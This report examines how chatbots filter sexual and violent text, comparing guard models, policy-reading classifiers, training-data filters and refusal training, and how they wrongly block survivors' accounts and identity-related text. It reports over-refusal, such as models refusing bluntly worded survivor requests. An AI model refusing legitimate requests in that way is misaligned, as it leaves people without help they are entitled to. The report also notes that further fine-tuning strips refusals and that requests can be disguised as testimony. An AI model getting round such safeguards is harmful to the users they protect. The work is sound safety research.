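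Markov and colleagues warned that the classifier might have wrongly learned to give a text a higher sexual score because it contained the word "her". This bias would affect reports of what someone did to a woman.

OpenAI has since replaced this classifier with omni-moderation-latest, which has thirteen categories and accepts images as well as text. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that developers who set their own thresholds may have to adjust them. A threshold that lets survivors' messages through now could therefore block some of them after an update.

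Antypas and colleagues tested several kinds of filter on their posts from X. Their scores for sexually explicit text were as follows:

| System | F1 on sexually explicit posts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), trained on the researchers' posts | 85.8 |
| A 355-million-parameter model, trained on the same posts | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, given instructions but no examples | 84.0 |
| Perspective, Google's comment-scoring service | 81.0 |
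| Llama Guard 2 | 75.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 73.0 |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and models with more of them are usually more capable and more expensive. In this study, a small classifier trained on a few thousand relevant posts did as well as GPT-4o. The ready-made services were at a disadvantage because they had learned different definitions of sexual content, but a developer who buys one would have the same problem. The study had no category for violence.

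### Who labels the examples?

Some of the people who labelled examples of sexual abuse for OpenAI's early filter were contract workers in Kenya. In January 2023, TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* revealed their pay and working conditions. OpenAI had hired them through Sama, a San Francisco company that labelled data for several technology firms. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023), they earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour, and OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers had helped to develop a tool for tagging problematic content.

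BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) reports that the texts described child sexual abuse, murder, torture and incest in graphic detail. One man told TIME that he had recurring visions after reading one of them. "That was torture," he said, adding that by the end of each week he was disturbed from thinking about what he had read.

Labellers read a large amount of such text to produce the labels. According to Gizmodo, the labels would be used to train a filter for ChatGPT and to help OpenAI remove such text from its training data. Both uses would reduce how much of it users saw.

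These reports show that the work distressed at least some of the people who did it, but we can't tell from a few workers' accounts how common lasting trauma was. The same TIME reporter's investigation of Facebook's use of workers in Kenya led to a lawsuit and a successful vote to form a union, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

Developers can now have models do much of the labelling. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million prompts and replies. Several of the company's language models voted on the unlabelled texts, and people labelled a small sample for comparison. The models' votes agreed well with the human labels (F1 above 0.9).

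This spares people a lot of reading, but the new filter can copy the models' mistakes. If all the models label a detailed account of a rape as pornography, their vote will confirm the error and the filter will learn it. People still have to check difficult examples, preferably with better pay and support than Sama's workers had.

### Guard models

The first Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built at Meta, takes a single block of text with four parts:

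1. Instructions that tell the model whether to judge the user's message or the chatbot's reply.
2. A numbered list of categories, with descriptions of what is safe and unsafe in each.
3. The conversation.
4. The format for the answer.

The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If it writes "unsafe", it also lists the numbers of the categories that the text falls under. The probability it gives to the first word, the verdict, serves as a score, so a developer can set a threshold as with a classifier.

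A safe question can get an unsafe reply. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. A reply can also be safe when the request is not, as when a user asks for something prohibited and the chatbot refuses. Under Meta's rules on self-harm, the filter also needs the user's message to classify the reply. If a user expresses an intention to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources counts as unsafe, even if it is entirely supportive.

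The user's message is especially useful to a filter when the reply is short. The wording of "Yes, that happens to many people" is harmless, and a filter that sees only this reply can't tell whether it reassures a survivor or excuses a rapist.

Changing the list of categories changes what the filter looks for. During training, the researchers sometimes removed the category a text had violated and relabelled the text "safe", to teach the model to apply only the categories listed. In principle, a site for romance writers could delete the erotica category and keep the rest.

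The first Llama Guard had six categories. "Sexual Content" covered erotic statements and encouragement of sex acts. "Violence & Hate" covered hateful text and text that encouraged or helped with violence, but not scenes that were merely bloody. Meta's testers labelled 13,997 prompts, of which 1,750 belonged under violence and hate and only 283 under sexual content. A quarter of the whole set was kept for testing, which left a couple of hundred sexual examples for training, very few for learning to distinguish erotica, sex education and a disclosure of abuse.

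By the release of Llama Guard 2, Meta had separate categories for sexual content, sex-related crimes and the sexual exploitation of children. Antypas and colleagues counted all three as sexually explicit when they calculated the model's score of 75.5 in the table above, so that score doesn't measure how well it recognised sex crimes on their own.

Qwen3Guard has broader categories. Its "Violent" category includes depictions of violence as well as instructions for it. Its sexual category covers "any sexual imagery, references, or descriptions featuring individuals" and names rape among the illegal or unethical acts. The definition has no exception for testimony, news or medicine, so it would cover a survivor's police statement.

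However, Qwen3Guard's verdict has three levels: safe, unsafe and "controversial". A text is controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or if different services might disagree about it. Strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. Loose mode would presumably suit a service for survivors, while strict mode would suit a children's game.

This label is less useful than it sounds because of how the team created it. They trained pairs of models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, then had them judge text they hadn't trained on. They labelled text controversial when the two models in a pair disagreed, so the label marks borderline text. If both models confidently misjudge a survivor's account as unsafe, it will be labelled unsafe rather than controversial, and loose mode won't help.

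Choosing the mode separately for each test also inflates Qwen3Guard's published scores. The largest version has an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English tests of prompts, compared with 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. But that average uses the better mode for each test, which a developer can't know in advance. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competing filter called PolyGuard. On tests of replies, Qwen3Guard still leads with a fixed mode, scoring 83.6 in strict mode against 67.5 for Llama Guard 4.

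These scores combine all categories, with no separate results for sexual or violent text. The team also tested how well the model sorts text into categories, and it did well on most of them. That test used only text already known to be unsafe, so it can't show how much sexual or violent text the filter misses or how many acceptable texts it blocks.

### Models that apply a written policy

With a policy-reading model, the developer writes the rules and supplies them with every text. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download and run. Guard models can also accept new categories, but they start with definitions learned in training, whereas OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to work from whatever policy it receives.

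The user guide recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions of terms, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and short borderline examples. Early tests suggested that the ideal policy length is 400 to 600 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The guide advises against vague words such as "usually" and suggests sending unclear cases to a person. The model writes out its reasoning about the policy before it answers, and the developer can ask for only a verdict or for the rule and reason behind it as well.

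This design could add the category for survivors' accounts that other filters lack. A developer might write that text breaks the rules if it presents a rape as exciting, and that a person's own account is acceptable however detailed it is. The novelist's and survivor's requests from the beginning of this report could serve as boundary examples. The guide's sample policy on spam also gives each text two labels, one for what it contains and one for what it asks for. The same approach could separate a finished police statement that describes a rape from a request for pornography depicting one.

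The developer can revise such a policy in minutes and test it on old messages before using it. But someone who wants pornography could still present a request as testimony.

In March 2026, OpenAI released six ready-made policies for services used by teenagers (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). Three of them cover "graphic sexual content", "graphic violent content" and "romantic or violent roleplay". The roleplay policy is unusual because it names a form of interaction as well as a subject. Most category lists would treat a violent scene the same way whether a teenager read it or acted it out with a chatbot. OpenAI developed the policies with advice from the child-safety groups Common Sense Media and everyone.AI, and describes them as a starting point that developers should adapt.

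OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares gpt-oss-safeguard with other models on two public tests. One contains the texts that OpenAI released with its 2022 classifier. The other, ToxicChat, contains messages that people sent to an open chatbot. The table adds the Qwen team's results for two guard models on the same tests.

| Model | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version (120b) | 82.9 | 79.3 |
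| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version (20b) | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking, a larger general model | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters, strict mode | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters, loose mode | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.5 | 51.3 |

OpenAI and the Qwen team used different instructions, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, the choice of policy matters more here than the size of the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard roughly matches a much larger general model, and a far smaller guard model roughly matches both if it is in the right mode. Qwen3Guard's score on ToxicChat changes by 14 points depending on whether it treats controversial text as safe or unsafe.

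None of these F1 scores is specific to sexual or violent text. The technical report's figures for sexual content measure whether gpt-oss-safeguard writes such content itself when someone uses it as a chatbot.

In a harder internal test, the models applied several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The 120b model got 46.3 per cent of the texts completely right, GPT-5 Thinking got 43.2 per cent and Safety Reasoner got 52.2 per cent. This scoring understates the models' accuracy on any single policy, but the results support the user guide's advice to test carefully before adding more policies to the same prompt.

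OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which also takes too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 per cent of all the computing power. The model's written reasoning can also include rules that aren't in the developer's policy, so a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model followed the policy.

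For some subjects, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier and sends only the texts it flags to a slower model. This suits survivors' messages quite well, since the classifier will often flag them for their vocabulary and the slower model can then recognise that they come from survivors. But the slower model can't catch anything the classifier misses, and implied threats or abuse may contain none of the words that would trigger a flag.

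### Judging a reply before it is finished

Most chatbots stream their replies, so a developer whose filter needs the whole reply must either hold the reply back until the check is complete or show it immediately and withdraw it if the filter flags it.

Suppose a model writes 400 tokens at 50 tokens a second, and a prohibited passage begins at the 301st token and continues to the end. Suppose also that each check is instant and recognises the passage at the first opportunity. The figures below are invented.

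| Method | Delay before text appears | Prohibited tokens shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the reply and check all of it | 8 seconds | 0 |
| Stream the reply and check it at the end | None | 100 |
| Stream it and check every 32 tokens | None | 20 |
| Stream it and check every 10 tokens | None | 10 |
| Check every 10 tokens and show only checked text | 0.2 seconds | 0 |

An ordinary guard model can check a reply every 32 tokens, but this is wasteful because it has to process the whole reply again each time. Qwen3Guard has a separate streaming version that processes each token only once. It uses two small classifiers attached to a language model, one for the user's message and one for each token of the reply. The filter flags a reply only after two tokens in a row are classified as unsafe or controversial, so a single odd score doesn't stop the reply.

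To train the filter, the team needed to know where each prohibited reply first became unsafe. They cut each reply off at successive points and had several models continue it. If at least 85 per cent of the continuations from a point were unsafe or controversial, they used another model to judge whether the text up to that point was already unsafe. They needed this second step because a harmless opening can easily lead to a harmful ending, and the filter shouldn't flag the opening.

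In 813 replies where people had marked the first bad sentence, the filter's first flag fell within that sentence about 86 per cent of the time. The streaming version scored around two points lower than the version that checks complete text, a fairly small loss given how much sooner it stops. It still requires a second language model to run alongside the chatbot.

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a second model by reusing calculations the chatbot has already made. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. PGuard copies these numbers from three chosen layers and combines them using weights that can vary from token to token. A small classifier then turns the result into scores for 29 categories. PGuard doesn't change the chatbot, and it can score the user's message before the reply begins.

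The simplest version judges each position separately. Two others keep a record of what came before, because a threat or an assault may take several sentences to become clear. One of them uses running averages:

*new average = α × current numbers + (1 − α) × previous average*

A larger α gives more weight to the latest token and less to the earlier text. PGuard keeps several averages with different values of α, then combines them with the current numbers. The other version uses a small recurrent network, which learns what to keep and discard.

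Scores were steadier when the filter used a running average. About 93 per cent of the replies flagged by that version had a run of 50 consecutive tokens with scores above 0.5, compared with 60 to 69 per cent of those flagged by the simplest version. A filter whose score jumps at one alarming word and then drops has some of the weakness of a blocklist, and would be a poor choice for a reply that has to mention rape.

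PGuard can report a score every ten tokens instead of at every token, in which case the next check is at most nine tokens away. In the tests, PGuard slowed the chatbot's output by less than 3 per cent, while running a separate large guard model raised the cost of the service to as much as 2.7 times the original. On safety tests of replies, its best version with a 9-billion-parameter chatbot had an F1 of 0.860, compared with 0.830 for the streaming Qwen3Guard in strict mode, but the PGuard version also blocked more acceptable replies.

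Lin and colleagues found that, of the unsafe replies PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3 per cent within the first tenth of their length. This figure excludes the replies it missed. Much of the early detection may also be due to the test material, since an answer to an openly harmful question is often harmful from the start, and the chatbot's internal numbers already reflect the question. A love story that becomes violent on its third page would be a harder test of early detection.

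The paper gives no separate scores for sexual or violent text. One of PGuard's categories combines pornography with non-consensual sexual conduct, and another covers the abuse of children. PGuard also has categories for threats and for encouraging harm, but none specifically for graphic violence. Each category has its own threshold. In one version, the threshold for the combined sexual category is 0.52 for users' messages and 0.73 for replies. A developer can raise or lower these thresholds but can't use them to allow consensual erotica while blocking rape scenes, because both contribute to the same score.

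PGuard also needs access to the chatbot's internal calculations, so a company that only rents a model over the internet can't add it. PGuard must be trained again for each new model, even one from the same family.

Checking early also has a drawback for readers. A filter at the tenth token has the user's request but very little of the reply, while a whole-reply check can use the ending to interpret the beginning. If the filter wrongly stops a survivor's police statement halfway through, the text may break off mid-sentence as it describes the assault. A service could avoid this by pausing the display when a score rises and sending the text to a slower model before deciding whether to stop, though she would wait a few seconds longer for the rest of her statement.

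## Can a model be trained not to write it?

A filter leaves the model able to write the text, so the filter has to catch it every time. Developers can also change the model itself, at two points. Pretraining teaches the model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents, and developers can first remove sexual and violent pages from that collection. In later training, developers show the model good answers, which can include refusals, and reward it for producing similar ones.

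### Removing pages before training

Developers can't read billions of pages, so they sort them with blocklists and classifiers. The creators of C4, a widely used collection of web text, dropped every page containing any word from a public list of obscene terms, as Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*.

The team behind Apertus, an open model, used a classifier to score pages in nine languages for toxicity and removed the highest-scoring 5 per cent in each (*Apertus*, 2025). This removes the same share whether a language's pages are mostly harmless or full of abuse. The classifier's main training labels covered several kinds of bias, along with violence and abuse, but not explicit sex. The filter might therefore keep consensual erotica and remove a history of domestic violence.

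A filter with two thresholds can treat borderline text more carefully. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing the smaller datasets used in later training, accepts text with a low toxicity score, rejects text with a high one, and can send anything in between to a language model to check. Its documentation suggests raising the lower threshold for clinical, legal and social-science text, so that more of it passes without that check. The filter would then be more likely to keep a court judgment about a rape, if the judgment scored below the upper threshold.

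Longpre and colleagues measured how filtering affects a model. They pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently prepared data. To filter for toxicity, they scored pages from 0 to 1 with Perspective, the comment-scoring service, and removed those above a chosen score. Stricter filtering produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. The models also became worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects:

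| Pages removed | Share of data kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

Some of this loss may come from training on less data. But when the researchers instead removed 27 per cent of the data for low quality, average scores rose by 1.2, so a smaller dataset doesn't always lower them. The models that recognised toxic text best were trained on data with the *least* toxic pages removed.

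Books are a particular problem because, in one large collection, they contained more sexual and profane text than other sources but also scored higher for quality. Removing them, which cut the data by about 7 per cent, reduced toxic output but also reduced recognition of toxic text and lowered question-answering scores by 2.7. A filter that works on whole documents can discard an entire novel because of one rape scene.

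Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output before the models had any training in how to behave, which chatbots now receive in large amounts. Li, Chen and colleagues tested pretraining and behaviour training together in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, then added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, in proportions from 0 to 25 per cent. The table shows how toxic the models' output was on two tests, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts, where lower is better.

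| Later training | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 and 31.2 | 49.5 and 46.1 |
| Examples of good answers | 39.3 and 28.0 | 37.6 and 25.8 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 and 29.7 | 27.5 and 13.0 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic at first but ended up less toxic. The benefit peaked when 4chan made up 10 to 15 per cent of the training data. The researchers attribute this to how models represent toxicity. In a model that has seen few toxic examples, the representation overlaps with unrelated concepts, which makes it harder to suppress toxicity alone.

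These results are a good reason to doubt that cleaner data always produces a better-behaved model. They don't show that developers should add pornography to training data, because the study measured general toxicity, and Toxigen concentrates on hostility towards minority groups.

Removing a subject may work differently from removing a tone. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed whole medical pages from the training data of some models and hid only the medical words from others. The largest model trained with the words hidden was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for the model trained without the pages. Hiding words also did less damage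 to the models' ability in related subjects such as biology.

Rathi and Radford then taught the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with hidden words refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary ones. The model with missing pages refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford's filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. If the same is true of sexual text, a model trained on little of it may identify a message as being about sex without being able to distinguish a rape fantasy from a rape report. But Rathi and Radford also argue that toxicity differs from medicine, because the words in toxic text also appear in many harmless contexts. Text about sexual violence probably falls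 somewhere between the two.

Developers can also rewrite or label difficult pages instead of removing them. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes using a language model to rewrite harmful passages so that they explain the risks and every sentence is safe to read on its own. That might suit a page that promotes violence, but it would ruin a survivor's memoir, because some of its sentences have to describe the violence.

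Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, left the text unchanged and inserted a label after every short passage, marking it as safe or as a particular kind of unsafe text. In their models, which had 1.7 billion parameters, labelling the pretraining text and not just the later training examples raised recall on unsafe replies from 80 to 91 per cent, while precision fell from 98 to 95 per cent. The labels came from a small version of Qwen3Guard, whose definition of sexual content has no exception for testimony. The researchers also trained the model to stop writing after an "unsafe" label, so a model like this might stop partway through a survivor's police statement.

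Their study also shows how much text a developer might have to remove. They created an artificial world of drugs and effects in which the only forbidden knowledge was which drug would cause a given injury. Even after they removed every statement of this knowledge, the models could often infer it from ordinary descriptions of side effects. Removing all mention of injuries mostly solved this, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73 to 54 per cent. The equivalent for preventing erotica might be removing text about anatomy, sex education and crime reporting.

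### Why refusals spread

To teach a model to refuse, a developer collects requests, decides which ones the model should decline, and trains it on suitable answers. In further training, the developer rewards the model for refusing prohibited requests and answering allowed ones. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that OpenAI traditionally trained its models this way, and that whether the model should refuse depended on what the user seemed to intend.

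In one example, OpenAI's o3 model answered a request that sounded like an engineering exercise, asking for details about setting off a pyrotechnic compound, but refused a blunter request for the same details. A survivor who writes bluntly could be refused for the same reason.

If most training messages that contain the word "rape" lead to a refusal, a model can easily learn to refuse whenever the word appears. Developers can weaken this pattern by adding acceptable requests that use the word.

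The way models represent refusal internally may contribute too. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They assembled eleven sets of prompts that models tend not to answer, for reasons including hate speech, help with crime, inappropriate topics and missing information. For each set, they calculated the average difference between a model's internal numbers on those prompts and on harmless ones. This gave a "direction", a numerical pattern associated with that kind of refusal.

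Joad and colleagues found several directions that govern refusal, where earlier research had suggested only one. Most pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of vague or impossible requests. Yet strengthening any of the directions made the model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. The researchers traced this to a core of internal features that all the refusals share, which is supplemented by features specific to particular subjects and styles.

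If ordinary refusal training also strengthens that core, teaching a model to refuse to write rape pornography could make it more likely to refuse to talk with a survivor. This is plausible but unproven, because the researchers strengthened the directions artificially and none of their prompt sets isolated sexual text.

### Answering part of a request

OpenAI's newer method, safe completion, judges the answer instead of the request. Yuan and colleagues first give a model the written policy for a category, such as "Erotic", and have it reason about the policy before answering. A second model discards answers that break the rules. The researchers then train the model on the remaining examples without the policy attached, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative.

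In the next stage, each answer receives a helpfulness score, *h*, and a safety score, *s*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r = h × s*

Suppose a user asks for an explicit love story and the policy forbids explicit detail. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit story | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
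| Refusal that suggests another kind of story | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Romantic story without explicit detail | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The model gets the most reward when it writes as much of the story as the policy allows. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, the model writes a steamy but non-explicit story set on a train and tells the user what it left out.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, covering illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and private information. They compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. When the user's intent seemed malicious, the safe-completion version was about as safe as the other and scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful.

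There is less evidence for sexual text. More than half of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour, and the larger safety gains in the controlled comparison were for illicit behaviour and hate. GPT-5 Thinking gave safer answers than o3 to erotic prompts, but those models differ in many other ways. Human reviewers preferred the safe-completion models overall, but they saw only prompts about illicit behaviour, so they did not judge whether a toned-down love story was a satisfying answer.

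Leaving out detail isn't always safe, either. A general overview is a sensible answer to someone who asks how thieves steal cars, but a survivor's police statement needs the detail that a safe completion might remove.

Other researchers try to improve the refusal without changing when the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals. This makes a justified refusal more useful, but a survivor who should have received help with her statement still doesn't get it.

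### Training compared with a separate filter

Each approach has different practical strengths. In the table, "weights" means a model's parameters. Anyone who downloads them can run the model and train it further.

| | Filtering the training data | Training the model's answers | Separate filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Updating it** | Requires a new model | Requires more training and testing | Often needs only a new threshold or policy |
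| **Auditing it** | Shows what was removed, not what the model learned | Relies mostly on sample replies | Can use any set of labelled texts |
| **Adapting it to customers** | Same data for everyone | Possible through instructions | Separate settings for each service |
| **Keeping it once weights are public** | Lasts longest | Wears away with further training | Users can leave it out |

The clearest advantage of a filter is that it is easy to update. A company that discovers it is blocking survivors can change a threshold the same day, without retraining the model. Even the small models in the 4chan study each took up to 12 hours to train on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and a commercial model takes far more computing time.

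A filter is also easier to audit because researchers can test it without a chatbot. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) tests Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, and four filters used on training data, including the sexual word list used to filter C4, on the same set of sentences. An auditor can count a trained model's refusals but can't easily tell which training examples caused them.

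Training can let a model's behaviour vary somewhat between customers, through adjustable defaults like OpenAI's. But if developers left the relevant text out of pretraining, no instruction can restore what the model would have learned from it.

Training is more useful than filtering when a model's weights are public. A company that runs its own model can check every message, but it can't make people who download the model use a filter. Trained behaviour comes with the download, though further training can weaken it. In tests by Li, Tang and colleagues, their model complied with none of the harmful requests after further training on harmless maths problems when the developer controlled the process, but with about 21 per cent without those controls. When the further training was deliberately harmful, the figure rose from 7 to about 80 per cent.

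Knowledge that a model never acquired is harder to restore than knowledge targeted by "unlearning", which tries to remove it after pretraining. Rathi and Radford tested this with medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the filtered model trained with medical words hidden needed 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned model.

Sexual text may not show the same advantage. Medicine depends on facts that a model can't easily infer, but a sex scene needs little specialised knowledge, and a model trained on romance novels and biology textbooks already has most of it. A few explicit passages that a filter missed might also be enough for a model to learn to write such scenes. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

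## What do filters block by mistake?

In this invented example, a chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 5,000 break the rules. Two output filters each catch 95 per cent of the prohibited replies, but they block different shares of the 995,000 acceptable ones.

| | Filter A: 2% false-positive rate | Filter B: 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited replies caught | 4,750 | 4,750 |
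| Acceptable replies wrongly blocked | 19,900 | 995 |
| Precision | 19% | 83% |

Filter A sounds accurate, yet about four in five of the replies it blocks are acceptable, because 2 per cent of 995,000 is a much larger number than 95 per cent of 5,000. In general,

*precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))*

where *r* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate and *p* is the share of all text that breaks the rules. When *p* is small, precision depends mostly on *f*. If filter A caught every prohibited reply, its precision would rise only from 19 to 20 per cent. If prohibited replies were ten times as common, its precision would be 71 per cent without any change to the filter. On a test set that was half prohibited and half acceptable it would be 98 per cent, so a developer who relied on that test would badly underestimate the number of wrongful blocks.

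A low overall false-positive rate can also hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose 1,000 of the acceptable replies help survivors of sexual violence. Filter B could block 500 of them and still make only 995 mistakes in total, so its overall false-positive rate would remain 0.1 per cent.

### Whose text do filters block?

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) looked for such groups in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* by testing five moderation services on about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and about 23,700 longer ones, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. They tagged texts that related to any of nine groups and counted a summary as acceptable if the film or episode was rated PG-13, TV-14 or milder. They then divided each group's false-positive rate by the rate for the whole dataset, so a ratio of 2 means a service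 wrongly flagged the group's text twice as often as average. For the two services that return only scores, they compared typical scores instead.

| Service | Worst ratio on short texts | Worst ratio on longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service (flags) | 2.19 (non-Christian) | 5.05 (men) |
| Llama Guard | 2.33 (white) | 2.35 (non-Christian) |
| Claude, with a moderation prompt | 1.97 (white) | 2.96 (men) |
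| Google's moderation service (scores) | 1.20 (non-Christian) | 3.58 (non-Christian) |
| Perspective (scores) | 1.58 (LGBT) | 1.22 (men) |

Claude wrongly flagged 8 per cent of the acceptable longer texts overall and about 25 per cent of those about men. The difference may be due to violence rather than to the mention of men, since films that people tag as being about men may contain more violence. When the researchers read samples of the wrongly flagged summaries, violence was the most common theme. In OpenAI's sample of 50, 29 summaries contained violence and 25 contained sexual content.

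Another of their datasets tests the effect of identity words alone by putting different ones into the same short phrases. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged almost none of these phrases for most groups, but it flagged the LGBT versions 3.6 times as often as average and the straight versions 1.8 times as often. Words for sexual orientation therefore caused some of the mistakes by themselves. The services tended to flag text about sexual orientation as sexual, text about disability as self-harm, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful. A lesbian survivor's account could get a higher sexual score both for the words that describe the abuse and for the words that name her orientation, and neither would be a good reason to block it.

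Filters have also mistakenly removed pages that mention sexual orientation from training data. The C4 dataset's creators filtered web pages with a word list originally used to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity, and some of those removed discussed same-sex marriage.

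The list also removed 42 per cent of the pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. Software labelled each page's dialect, so some labels will be wrong, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Dodge and colleagues advised against using any blocklist to build training data.

Guard models can take context into account, so they ought to behave quite differently from a word list. The June 2026 audit in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* measured how differently, using more than 300,000 sentences from the web. The researchers compared filters with Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

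*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means two filters agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. Suppose each filter flags 10 per cent of sentences. If they flagged at random, they would agree on 82 per cent, mostly because both would let the sentence through. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

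The sexual word list had a kappa of 0.50 with Qwen3Guard, 0.50 with the guard model MD-Judge, and 0.25 with Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, so each agreed with a word list that ignores context almost as well as with the other guard model. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since pornography contains sexual words. But two linguistics students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 91.3 per cent of those the guard models flagged.

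That figure probably overstates the problem, and it is not a false-positive rate. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they asked the students whether to remove text from training data, not whether a chatbot should show it to a user. The students also disagreed with each other fairly often (kappa = 0.46). Their reasons for keeping text are still useful. They wanted to keep 76 sentences for practical information and 16 as first-person testimony.

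The audit also compared sentences that mentioned different groups. The table gives the percentage that each system flagged.

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | 31.3 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 |

These percentages are high because they cover only sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged. They don't measure how often a guard model would flag an ordinary sentence about a woman, and some of the flagged sentences really were advertisements for sexual services. But the difference between men and women is consistent across the four systems and fits the earlier worry that OpenAI's first classifier had learned to treat "her" as a sign of sexual content.

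An older experiment found a similar difference in a chatbot's refusals. In *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o*, Balestri (2024) sent the model a set of short requests, 30 times each. In one matched pair of sexual requests, the model answered the version about a man 7 times and never answered the version about a woman. In a matched pair of violent requests, the counts were 24 and 0. Many of these refusals were probably right, so the mistake is the unequal treatment. Balestri tested only a few phrases and used a framing meant to make the model more permissive, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary requests in 2024, let alone to current models.

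The group most affected seems to depend on the kind of text as well as on the filter. The studies don't show that filters always penalise text about women, and Proebsting and colleagues found some of the largest ratios for men, in summaries full of fights and shootings.

### Stories, lessons and health questions

Filters on fiction have drawn complaints since the first popular products. In April 2021, Latitude added a filter to its text-adventure game AI Dungeon to stop sexual stories about children. The game ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, and players could write almost anything. Players soon complained that the filter interrupted innocent scenes, such as one that mentioned an "8-year-old laptop". Many were also angry that Latitude's staff might read private stories that the filter had flagged. We can't calculate an error rate from these complaints, because players saw only their own blocks and couldn't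 count the correct ones.

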